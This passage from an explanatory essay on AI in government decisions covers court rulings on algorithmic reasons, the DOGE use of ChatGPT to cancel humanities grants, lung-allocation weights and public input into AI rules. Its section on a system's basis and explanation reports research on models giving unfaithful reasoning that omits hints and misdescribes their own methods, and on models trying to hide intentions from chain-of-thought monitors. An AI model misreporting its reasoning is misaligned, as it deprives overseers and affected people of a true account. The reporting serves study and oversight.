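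Accessibility is a separate problem. Nobody can read a neural network's rules from its numerical settings, and researchers often can't explain why one design works better than another. Systems may also fail in unexpected ways, and companies may keep them secret. Beckman and his colleagues accept that human brains are opaque too; a police officer who recognizes a suspect, for example, can't explain how she did it. But they argue that AI makes things worse because several kinds of opacity add up, as they would for a defendant who faced secret laws, secret evidence and an anonymous judge.

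The distinction between individual and statistical reasons is less sharp than the speeding example suggests. An income gap in a family's file is a fact about that family, but it is evidence of overpayment only because such gaps often accompany overpayments, so a caseworker who asks about it is also relying on a pattern. The distinction matters more for what the agency does next. A pattern is a reasonable basis for asking a claimant for a payslip, since that is how the agency learns about her own case, but a poor basis for demanding money, as the Australian government had to concede in Amato's Robodebt case.

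Beckman and his colleagues accept some government uses of machine learning. Where officials never explained a step, such as recognizing a face on a driving license, software that does the same thing doesn't deprive anyone of reasons. In other cases, they think an agency can use an opaque system if the institutions around it are public and give reasons. The agency must openly justify introducing the system, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use such systems themselves. Furendal argues in *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* that software with fixed rules may be good enough for routine applications, but that governments lose legitimacy if they fully hand over decisions that involve value judgments to machine learning.

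This compromise is workable, but it moves much of the burden to the appeal. A family has to appeal to find out whether the system was wrong about it, and the public finds out only if somebody collects the results.

### What European courts have required

European judges have turned the same concerns into specific duties. A Dutch case from May 2017 concerned permits for farms and other projects that release nitrogen near protected nature areas. The government used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen would reach each area. The Council of State warned that such a program could become a "black box" for people who wanted to challenge a permit. It held that the authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation, completely, in good time and without being asked.

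At the time, the same court was still upholding the rule that made Dutch parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance for one gap in their records. A tax official could have explained the rule in one sentence, and it would have met any standard of transparency. A duty to give reasons exposes a harsh choice of means, but the choice won't change unless someone with the power to change it objects.

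In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council allowed agencies to base an individual decision on an algorithm alone, on several conditions. The agency must disclose that it used an algorithm, the person must be able to appeal to a human, and the system may not use sensitive data such as health or religion. The official in charge must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the system handled her case. The council concluded that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the official's control and approval. This would rule out an AI agent that adjusts its own threshold each month and then decides cases by itself, however well it performs. It would still allow a system that learns from data and then stays fixed while an official answers for it.

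After a 2015 school reform, Italy hired a large number of teachers at once and used an algorithm to assign them to posts. Some were sent far from home, to places that didn't seem to match their rank or preferences, and nobody could tell them why. In April 2019 the Italian Council of State held that such an algorithm is an administrative rule in mathematical form, so citizens and judges must be able to know it, including its priorities and the weight it gives each item of data. The court also required an explanation of the legal rule that the formula expressed. In December 2019 it added that a human must be able to check an automated decision and confirm or reject it.

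The Italian approach suits software that applies written rules, since its formula can be translated into legal terms. It is much harder to apply to a model with millions of parameters, because no sentence in a statute corresponds to any of them. The agency could still translate the parts that people chose, such as the outcome the model predicts and the threshold.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her as a bad risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company responsible must explain, in a way she can understand, which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complicated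 formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Although this dispute involved a business, the law also covers public authorities.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when someone uses a "high-risk" system to make a decision that seriously affects a person. The category includes systems that help decide who qualifies for public benefits. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right is modest, since an agency could answer truthfully that the system produced a score and a caseworker considered it. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The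 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because the right depends on a system's high-risk status, people may not be able to use it before then.

### The grants that ChatGPT sorted

A 2026 American case concerned officials who let a language model supply the grounds for a decision. In April 2025 the Trump administration canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. This was the agency's largest mass termination since Congress created it in 1965, according to *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, chose which grants to cancel. Scholarly organizations and authors sued.

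Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, used ChatGPT to look for grants that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They gave it descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They wanted a yes or no and an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Fox didn't tell ChatGPT what "DEI" meant and testified that he didn't know how it understood the term. The staff had not examined the applications themselves, as CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports.

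One of the grants supported an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. ChatGPT labeled it as DEI. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, testified that he considered the project neither DEI-related nor wasteful, but DOGE overruled him and put his signature on the cancellation letters, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

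Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. Judge Colleen McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). She ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that Congress had never given DOGE the power to make them. In her view, a new administration may pursue its own funding priorities but may not suppress ideas it dislikes. She also found that DOGE had not cared whether a grant "fell outside NEH's statutory purposes", according to KSL's *Judge rules humanities grant terminations by DOGE were unlawful, discriminatory*.

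The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the individual grants. The ruling reportedly rested on the Constitution and a lack of authority, so it doesn't establish how *State Farm* applies to a language model's output. It is also the decision of a single trial court. But it is clear that officials who use a model to find reasons have to answer for those reasons as their own, and that principle is probably easy to extend.

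The case is less encouraging about whether citizens can check fidelity for themselves. The cancellation letters didn't reveal how DOGE had chosen the grants. The plaintiffs learned about the prompt through litigation that took about a year, in which they could demand government documents and question Fox and Cavanaugh under oath. Few families with a disputed benefit debt could do the same.

### A system's basis and its explanation

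Even if DOGE's staff had defined DEI carefully, their prompt would have had another defect, because it required the answer before the explanation. A language model writes in order, so unless the version they used reasoned before it replied, the explanation could not have influenced the answer and was at best a plausible account of it.

A factor belongs to the *basis* of a decision if changing it could have changed the result. A *justification* is a text that presents the decision as reasonable. With language models, the two often don't match. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude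 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had produced it.

Another Anthropic team, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), traced the internal steps an earlier model took to add 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model's answer was correct, but when asked how it had done the addition, it wrongly said it had used the method children learn at school, in which they carry the one.

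Other research is more reassuring. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely accompanies an answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. If a task is too hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to contain much of the work, and the researchers found it difficult to get models to hide their intentions there. All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may behave differently. The distinction is still useful for an agency, because a model's working notes on a complicated file are better evidence of the basis for a decision than a letter it drafts after another program has produced the score.

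The agency can test an explanation by changing a copy of the file and running the system again. Suppose the system gives a family a score of 0.62, the threshold is 0.5, and the letter to the family cites a gap between its declared income and its employer's report. When an auditor removes the gap, the score falls only to 0.55, so the system would still have selected the family. When the auditor restores the gap and changes the address, the score falls to 0.38. The letter cited a real feature of the file, but the address affected the score more.

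Changing one detail in a file to see whether the decision changes is close to what the EU's court suggested in the credit case, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network's inner workings. But two factors may matter only in combination, and a file with one altered detail may resemble no real family. The test also shows only what the system responded to, so someone still has to decide whether the law allows an address as a reason.

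Defenders of AI can reply that officials rationalize too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Caputo cites this work to argue that the existing duty to give reasons holds officials accountable for what they say they did, which may differ from what they did. A claims examiner who turns down a disability application may not know her own grounds. Caputo thinks AI could eventually do better because researchers can examine a network's internal activity. Auditors can also run the same case through a system a thousand times with one detail changed, whereas an examiner would remember the file.

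The reply is strong against anyone who thinks that human reasons are transparent, but weaker against the duty to give reasons, because an official who states a reason also commits herself to it. If an examiner writes that a missing medical report was decisive, her colleagues can ask why she approved a similar claim last week, a court can question her, and she can lose her job for lying. Fox's testimony revealed more about the canceled grants than ChatGPT's explanations did. An AI system may be easier to check than an examiner if auditors can rerun it freely, but it is harder to check if the vendor refuses them access, because nobody can cross-examine it.

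### Records, triggers and audits

Caputo proposes requiring agencies to include in the official record a *Model and System Dossier* for each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. He prefers this to having courts demand explanations from AI in the traditional form, because an agency might then win by telling a good story about its system's output. The dossier would cover the system's role and data, how often it makes mistakes and for which groups, attempts to make it fail, every change since its introduction, and the officials responsible for it. People could challenge a decision by pointing to what the dossier lacked. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a much longer dossier than one that sorts mail.

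Caputo would treat an update as a change of rule if the update substantially altered how often the system approves claims, which factors it relies on, how it treats different groups, or its basic design. Suppose a retrained model refuses the same share of disability claims as before but now relies on medical evidence instead of work history. Applicants need to know, because they would prepare their cases differently. The agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects, which is less than the full procedure for a new rule.

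Under Caputo's third proposal, *deference to audit*, a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had verified the agency's testing and monitoring. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors missed. Judges, who already know how to check whether someone followed a procedure, would leave the statistics to experts. Audit teams inside agencies, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would share the work.

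This would improve on a letter nobody can verify, but an audit only measures a system against a standard that somebody chose. The American hospital software that understated Black patients' needs predicted medical costs accurately, so it would have passed an audit of its accuracy. Caputo's requirement to report results separately for each group might have caught the problem if auditors had compared illness as well as cost. Agencies may also neglect the paperwork, as Brookings found with the risk information they already have to provide. Court review would give agencies more reason to comply, but only if someone sues.

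Caputo thinks his plan will work only if the cost of checking AI grows more slowly than the complexity of what the AI does. Otherwise, the dossier will be one more layer of procedure.

He also warns against *values laundering*, in which officials hide a political choice behind a system that looks neutral. An agency might say that the software set the threshold, when its managers had decided that wrongful investigations mattered little. He proposes requiring agencies to record their value-laden settings, including the error rates they tolerate, and explain how they chose them. For choices that involve fundamental disagreements, such as privacy against security, he would have AI set out the options and who gains or loses from each, and leave the decision to democratic institutions. This duty requires much more than describing how the system works, because even a complete technical description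 of a model that gives delay zero weight would not show that someone should have considered delay.

### Who stands behind the reasons

A dossier names responsible officials, but that doesn't give them any control. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin focus on this problem in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They use the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as the decision-maker. In their view, software can't take on responsibility because accountability works through rewards and penalties that a person can't simply switch off, but developers can delete or rewrite whatever makes an AI system respond to a penalty. The government tried to use an ethics sink when it argued that ChatGPT had sorted the grants, and McMahon rejected the argument.

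Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from design choices, so agencies can avoid them. Their framework has three rules. An agency must keep clear and fair lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The people who use a system must be able to verify that its output is correct and appropriate. And the agency should introduce AI only where this harms neither its faithful execution of the law nor its *stewardship*, the long-term stability that a civil service provides when governments change. Accountability is fair only if the person who takes the blame was free to decide otherwise, and a caseworker who has ten minutes per file and a manager who dislikes exceptions is not.

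The verification rule doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works inside. If a system highlights the disputed points in two documents, an official can read both and check whether it found them. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks are always possible in government, because people can read both the laws that go in and the results that come out.

That seems too optimistic for predictions. A caseworker can't verify a 0.25 probability of fraud by reading the file, and she will never learn about fraud among the families she leaves alone because of their low scores. The agency can learn how much fraud it is missing only by including some of those families in its random checks. If auditors investigate 300 families chosen at random from those the system scored at 0.05, they should find about 15 frauds. If they find 45, the system has been missing three times as many as it estimated. Even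 when the estimate is right, 285 honest families will have had to look for their payslips so that the agency could check its software. The agency also owes those families a reason for investigating them, and it can't find that reason in their files.

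## Can citizens set the trade-offs and limits as well as the aims?

Auditors need a standard that somebody has chosen, and the obvious solution is to have citizens choose it. Citizens would set the weights, constraints and trade-off schedules along with the aims, as Christiano thinks they must, leaving designers few political choices. One of the most detailed attempts to do this for a real formula concerns Americans who need a lung transplant.

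### The formula that ranks lung patients

When an organ donor dies in the United States, software ranks the patients who could use each organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules under federal oversight. For lungs, the rules used to sort patients into 36 classes, partly by distance from the donor, and rank them only within each class. A very ill patient 251 nautical miles away could therefore rank below a healthier one 249 miles away, as Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*.

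Since March 2023, each patient has had a single score from 0 to 100 for each lung on offer. Every goal has a weight *W*, which is the most points a patient can earn for it, and a rating *R* between 0 and 1:

score = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + *W*₃*R*₃ + …

The original weights were 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 20 for being under 18, 15 for traits such as blood type and height that make a patient hard to match, 10 for being near the donor hospital, and 5 for having donated an organ.

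The ratings matter as much as the weights. Survival has a straight scale, so a patient with a predicted three years of life in the five years after the transplant gets 15 of the 25 points. Urgency has a curve. If a patient can expect to live *d* days of the coming year without a transplant,

urgency points = 25 × (25<sup>1 − *d*/365</sup> − 1) / 24

A patient with half a year to live gets about 4 points, while a straight scale would give her 12.5. The OPTN's lung committee, made up of clinical experts and community representatives, chose a curved scale because losing a day matters more to someone who can wait four days than to someone who can wait a hundred.

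Anyone can use this formula to calculate a trade-off. Suppose a 15-year-old can expect to survive the whole year without a transplant. An adult with the same points for everything except age and urgency needs 20 urgency points to match her, and he gets them only if he can expect to live about 24 days or less without a transplant. Few public policies specify so exactly how much one consideration counts against another.

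### Asking people to compare goals in pairs

In summer 2020 the OPTN asked transplant professionals, patients and the public to compare six goals, two at a time. For each pair, participants picked the more important goal and rated the difference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The method finds the weights that best fit the answers. Someone who thinks urgency is twice as important as survival, and survival three times as important as a short journey, has implicitly weighted them 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. If she also says urgency is only four times as important as a short journey, no weights fit all three answers, so the method produces a compromise.

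*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. The average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise, or about half a minute per pair. The table compares the participants' weights with those in the formula and with those that an outside analysis inferred from the old rules for lungs from adult donors. Those rules put adults ahead of children.

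| Goal | Implied by the old rules | Public exercise, 2020 | Formula from 2023 | Formula from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being hard to match | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 4%, but in favor of adults | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having donated an organ | None | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Nearness to the donor | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

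The exercise seems to have influenced the policy. The old rules counted urgency twice as much as survival, every group of participants wanted survival to count for more, and the committee made the two equal. In a simulation, the new formula led to 260 deaths on the waiting list with equal weights and 231 with the old two-to-one ratio, compared with 435 under the old rules. Giving survival more weight, as the participants wanted, therefore added 29 simulated deaths on the waiting list, while the share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant stayed nearly the same. Citizens are supposed to make this kind of choice under the division of labor, but the participants had not seen these figures when they answered.

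The lung committee set the final weights, and the OPTN's board approved them in December 2021. The committee gave urgency more weight than the public had, and gave previous donors less than half the weight the public had. Alcorn had reminded the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. That was sensible, since the participants had volunteered and many worked in the field.

A more basic problem is that a weight means little until someone fixes the scale it applies to. The old rules' 81% for nearness comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and over realistic distances it is far lower. Similarly, whether a sick adult should come before a child depends on how sick the adult is, but participants compared the goals in general terms. OPTN (2020) reports that a member of the group preparing the exercise had not found it confusing,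 but warned that defining the goals more closely might make the comparisons harder.

### An emergency change to the weights

The formula helps patients only if people follow it. *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that officials skipped patients on waiting lists for nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reported that skipping had risen for lungs after the new formula took effect. Lungs are harder to place quickly when hospitals are far apart, so the OPTN's board told the lung committee to propose changes.

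The committee unanimously disliked changing the formula at that point, because skipping was already declining and there was little time for simulations. But it voted 9–0, with three abstentions, that if the board insisted on acting immediately, it should raise the weight on nearness from 10 to 15 and adopt a new distance scale. According to OPTN (2025), the board did so the same day by 30 votes to 2, using its emergency procedure.

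The change took effect on May 7, 2026, and the public could comment on it until July 3. It expires after a year unless the board makes it permanent. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation and 17 other patient groups had complained that the decision went ahead without clear public communication. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates* describes the committee as unanimously opposed, which fits the committee's discomfort but leaves out its conditional vote.

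All the other weights shrank in proportion, so the trade-offs among them are the same as before. The 15-year-old still outranks the adult until the adult has about 24 days to live. The trade-offs against distance changed much more than the weight did. Under the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a patient whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score about 2.8 points less than one at the donor's own hospital, and now scores 11.25 points less. The weight rose by half, but the penalty at that distance quadrupled because the new scale drops steeply beyond 400 miles. Citizens who had voted only on the weights would have missed most of the change.

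A similar score for kidneys is on hold. The OPTN held a separate pairwise exercise for kidneys in winter 2022 (OPTN, 2022), but in July 2025 HRSA paused new work on such scores until it had dealt with the skipping of patients. Many board members disagreed, and one asked why HRSA had told the board about the pause instead of asking it (OPTN, 2025). The skipping was a real problem, since transplant officials allocated 4,595 kidneys out of sequence in 2024, according to *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026). HRSA expected wider policy work to resume once it had hired a contractor to support it. When HRSA announced in July 2026 that it had awarded a contract for policy support, the public's answers about kidneys were four years old.

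### Combining weights that conflict

The lung committee had to turn many people's answers into one set of weights. WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019, kept people's differing judgments separate until there was a decision to make. The researchers worked with a Pittsburgh food charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organizations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own judgments. They could write scoring rules, or choose between pairs of possible recipients while software learned their preferences.

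For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients. Last place earned no points and each higher place earned one more, and the algorithm recommended the organizations with the most points. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the most weight to the charity's staff. The researchers found that the algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had, and that building it revealed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. But this was one local service, and the participants knew it well.

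Averaging people's weights is simpler than holding a vote on every decision, but the result can depend on how the agency words the question. Suppose the benefits agency asks two citizens how bad it is to miss a fraud, compared with investigating an honest person. One says four times as bad, and the other says a quarter as bad. By the threshold formula, the first wants a threshold of 0.2 and the second wants 0.8. The average of 4 and ¼ is 2.125, which implies a threshold of 0.32. If the agency had instead asked how bad it is to investigate an honest person, compared with missing a fraud, the same two citizens would have answered ¼ and 4. The average would still be 2.125, but it would imply a threshold of 0.68. In the earlier example with 10,000 claimants, the agency would check 1,500 people under the first wording and 500 under the second, even though the citizens' views are the same.

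A careful designer would multiply the two answers and take the square root, which gives 1 and a threshold of 0.5 however the agency words the question. The citizens would still disagree. A threshold of 0.5 is a compromise that neither asked for, and they might prefer to bargain or vote.

### Public input into the rules for AI models

AI companies have also asked the public about the rules for language models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting principles and another on principles its staff had written. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles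 showed less social bias. The project had a small effect on Anthropic's products, with the company adding a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for its commercial models in 2024.

OpenAI funded experiments in democratic input in 2023, but these never became binding, as One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* notes. In 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge how its models should respond to sensitive requests, and compared their answers with its own rules. It adopted some of the resulting suggestions and rejected others. Anthropic's staff, with feedback from outside experts, wrote the much longer set of principles that the company published in January 2026.

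One Project, an advocacy group, credits the Collective Intelligence Project with shaping both companies' guidelines. This is true in a modest sense, because the public gave advice and the companies decided what to do with it. The lung patients were in a similar position, but they could at least read the minutes to see how the board had voted.

### Assemblies before and after

One Project wants public input to be binding. It proposes citizens' assemblies, in which a lottery selects a cross-section of the population and members hear from experts before they deliberate. The assemblies would set goals and red lines for AI companies around the world, and a technical body would turn these into standards. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set rules for AI. But supporting panels in general is easier than accepting a particular panel's decision.

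Assemblies are better suited to setting limits and reviewing conduct than to handling emergencies. Suppose the benefits agency's system freezes thousands of payments overnight. Engineers have to find the fault within hours, and publishing the details might help fraudsters, so an assembly that meets over several weekends can't do this work. But it could decide beforehand how many wrongful freezes are acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency. For example, it might allow them to switch the system off but not to hold back anyone's rent money while they investigate. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the officials had stayed within these limits.

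France has tried something like both tasks. In 2019 and 2020, 150 people chosen by lot met over about nine months in the Citizens' Convention for Climate. They proposed 149 measures to cut emissions in a socially just way. One Project calls their recommendations binding, but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members met again in early 2021 and gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. Their review was public and clear, but it had no legal consequences. An assembly that reviews an AI system would need some power of its own, such as the power to suspend the system until the legislature responds.

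### No list is complete

The lung formula that took effect in 2023 had gone through years of preparation and public comment, but patients with blood type O then unexpectedly received transplants less often. They can usually accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients with other blood types can accept type O lungs too. The old rules had favored patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, and the new formula dropped this preference. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, wrote in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the simulations had underestimated how much the preference mattered and that the OPTN corrected the points that September.

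In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled a powerful system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. All of these attributes compete for limited resources. Neglecting an omitted attribute does not lower the system's score, so the system keeps shifting resources to the included ones.

Suppose citizens care about both the speed *s* and the accuracy *a* of benefit decisions. The agency has ten units of effort to divide between them, so *s* + *a* = 10. Citizens value the result at √*s* + √*a*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The agency has been slow and careful, and it now tells an AI system to maximize speed.

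| Speed | Accuracy | Value to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the system makes citizens better off, so early results would encourage the agency to continue. An equal split is best, at 4.47. Beyond that point, each gain in speed is worth less than the accuracy lost. The last unit adds 0.16 in speed and removes 1.00 in accuracy, but the system still makes the trade, leaving citizens with 3.16.

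A longer list helps in this example. If citizens care about *n* things in this way and the objective mentions *k* of them, the system achieves √(*k*/*n*) of the best possible value, which is 71% for one out of two and 95% for nine out of ten. But these results depend on the square roots, which imply that citizens can tolerate having no accuracy at all. Suppose they valued the result at ln *s* + ln *a* instead. Each halving of accuracy would then reduce the value by the same amount, so the loss would have no limit as accuracy approached zero. This would be true whether the objective left out one thing in a hundred or one in two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective indefinitely makes the outcome arbitrarily bad.

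Real attributes don't always compete. A simpler form can make decisions both faster and more accurate, and a system told only to increase speed might well recommend one. The result is most relevant once an agency has made the easy improvements and the system can improve one attribute only by worsening another.

### Limits, caution and questions

Citizens could add a hard limit. If the agency requires accuracy of at least 3, the system chooses a speed of 7, and citizens get 4.38, or 98% of the best result. Even a rough minimum recovers most of the loss, so limits are useful when nobody can state an exact trade-off. But citizens can set a minimum only for something they have thought of. Nobody would have set one for type O patients' chances without expecting the new formula to reduce them.

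Stopping early protects things that nobody listed, because existing practice reflects many concerns that people no longer think to mention. The agency could let the system move only three units from its starting point. If it started at a speed of 2, it would stop at 5, the best split. If it started at 5, it would stop at 8, which is worse but much better than 10. But this caution also protects bad practices, so an agency that has always treated some families harshly would improve only slowly.

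The third reply is for the system to ask when it is unsure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people can do better if they can revise the objective while the system works. In the example, the system could shift one unit and then ask whether citizens would rather have more speed or more accuracy. They would choose speed until the split was equal, without anyone having to write down a formula. This resembles the scheduled review of aims, but with much smaller changes between reviews. The approach fails if the system changes things faster than people can notice and answer.

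A system could also decide for itself when to ask. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes that a machine treat its stated objective as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, so that it acts cautiously in unfamiliar ones. A benefits system that had learned from ordinary wage earners might refer the first claim from a foster parent to an official. But it would have to recognize that the case was different, and the claim might look ordinary in the data.

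Each question put to citizens takes up their time. Suppose each of the 445 high-impact AI uses in the US federal inventory had a panel of 50 citizens that met for four days a year. The panels would need 22,250 people, or about one adult in 12,000. The US already runs jury trials, so it could easily manage this. But the other adults would live under choices they had no part in, so they would still need reasons to trust the panels and the AI systems.

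The panels would also need enough time to understand what they were deciding. Half a minute was too little for each lung comparison. If a panel could properly decide ten settings in four days, a system with 2,000 settings would need 200 panels. In practice the agency would pick ten settings and leave the rest to its engineers, and its managers could leave out any they didn't want to discuss. An independent auditor could choose the questions instead, starting with the settings that change the treatment of the most people.
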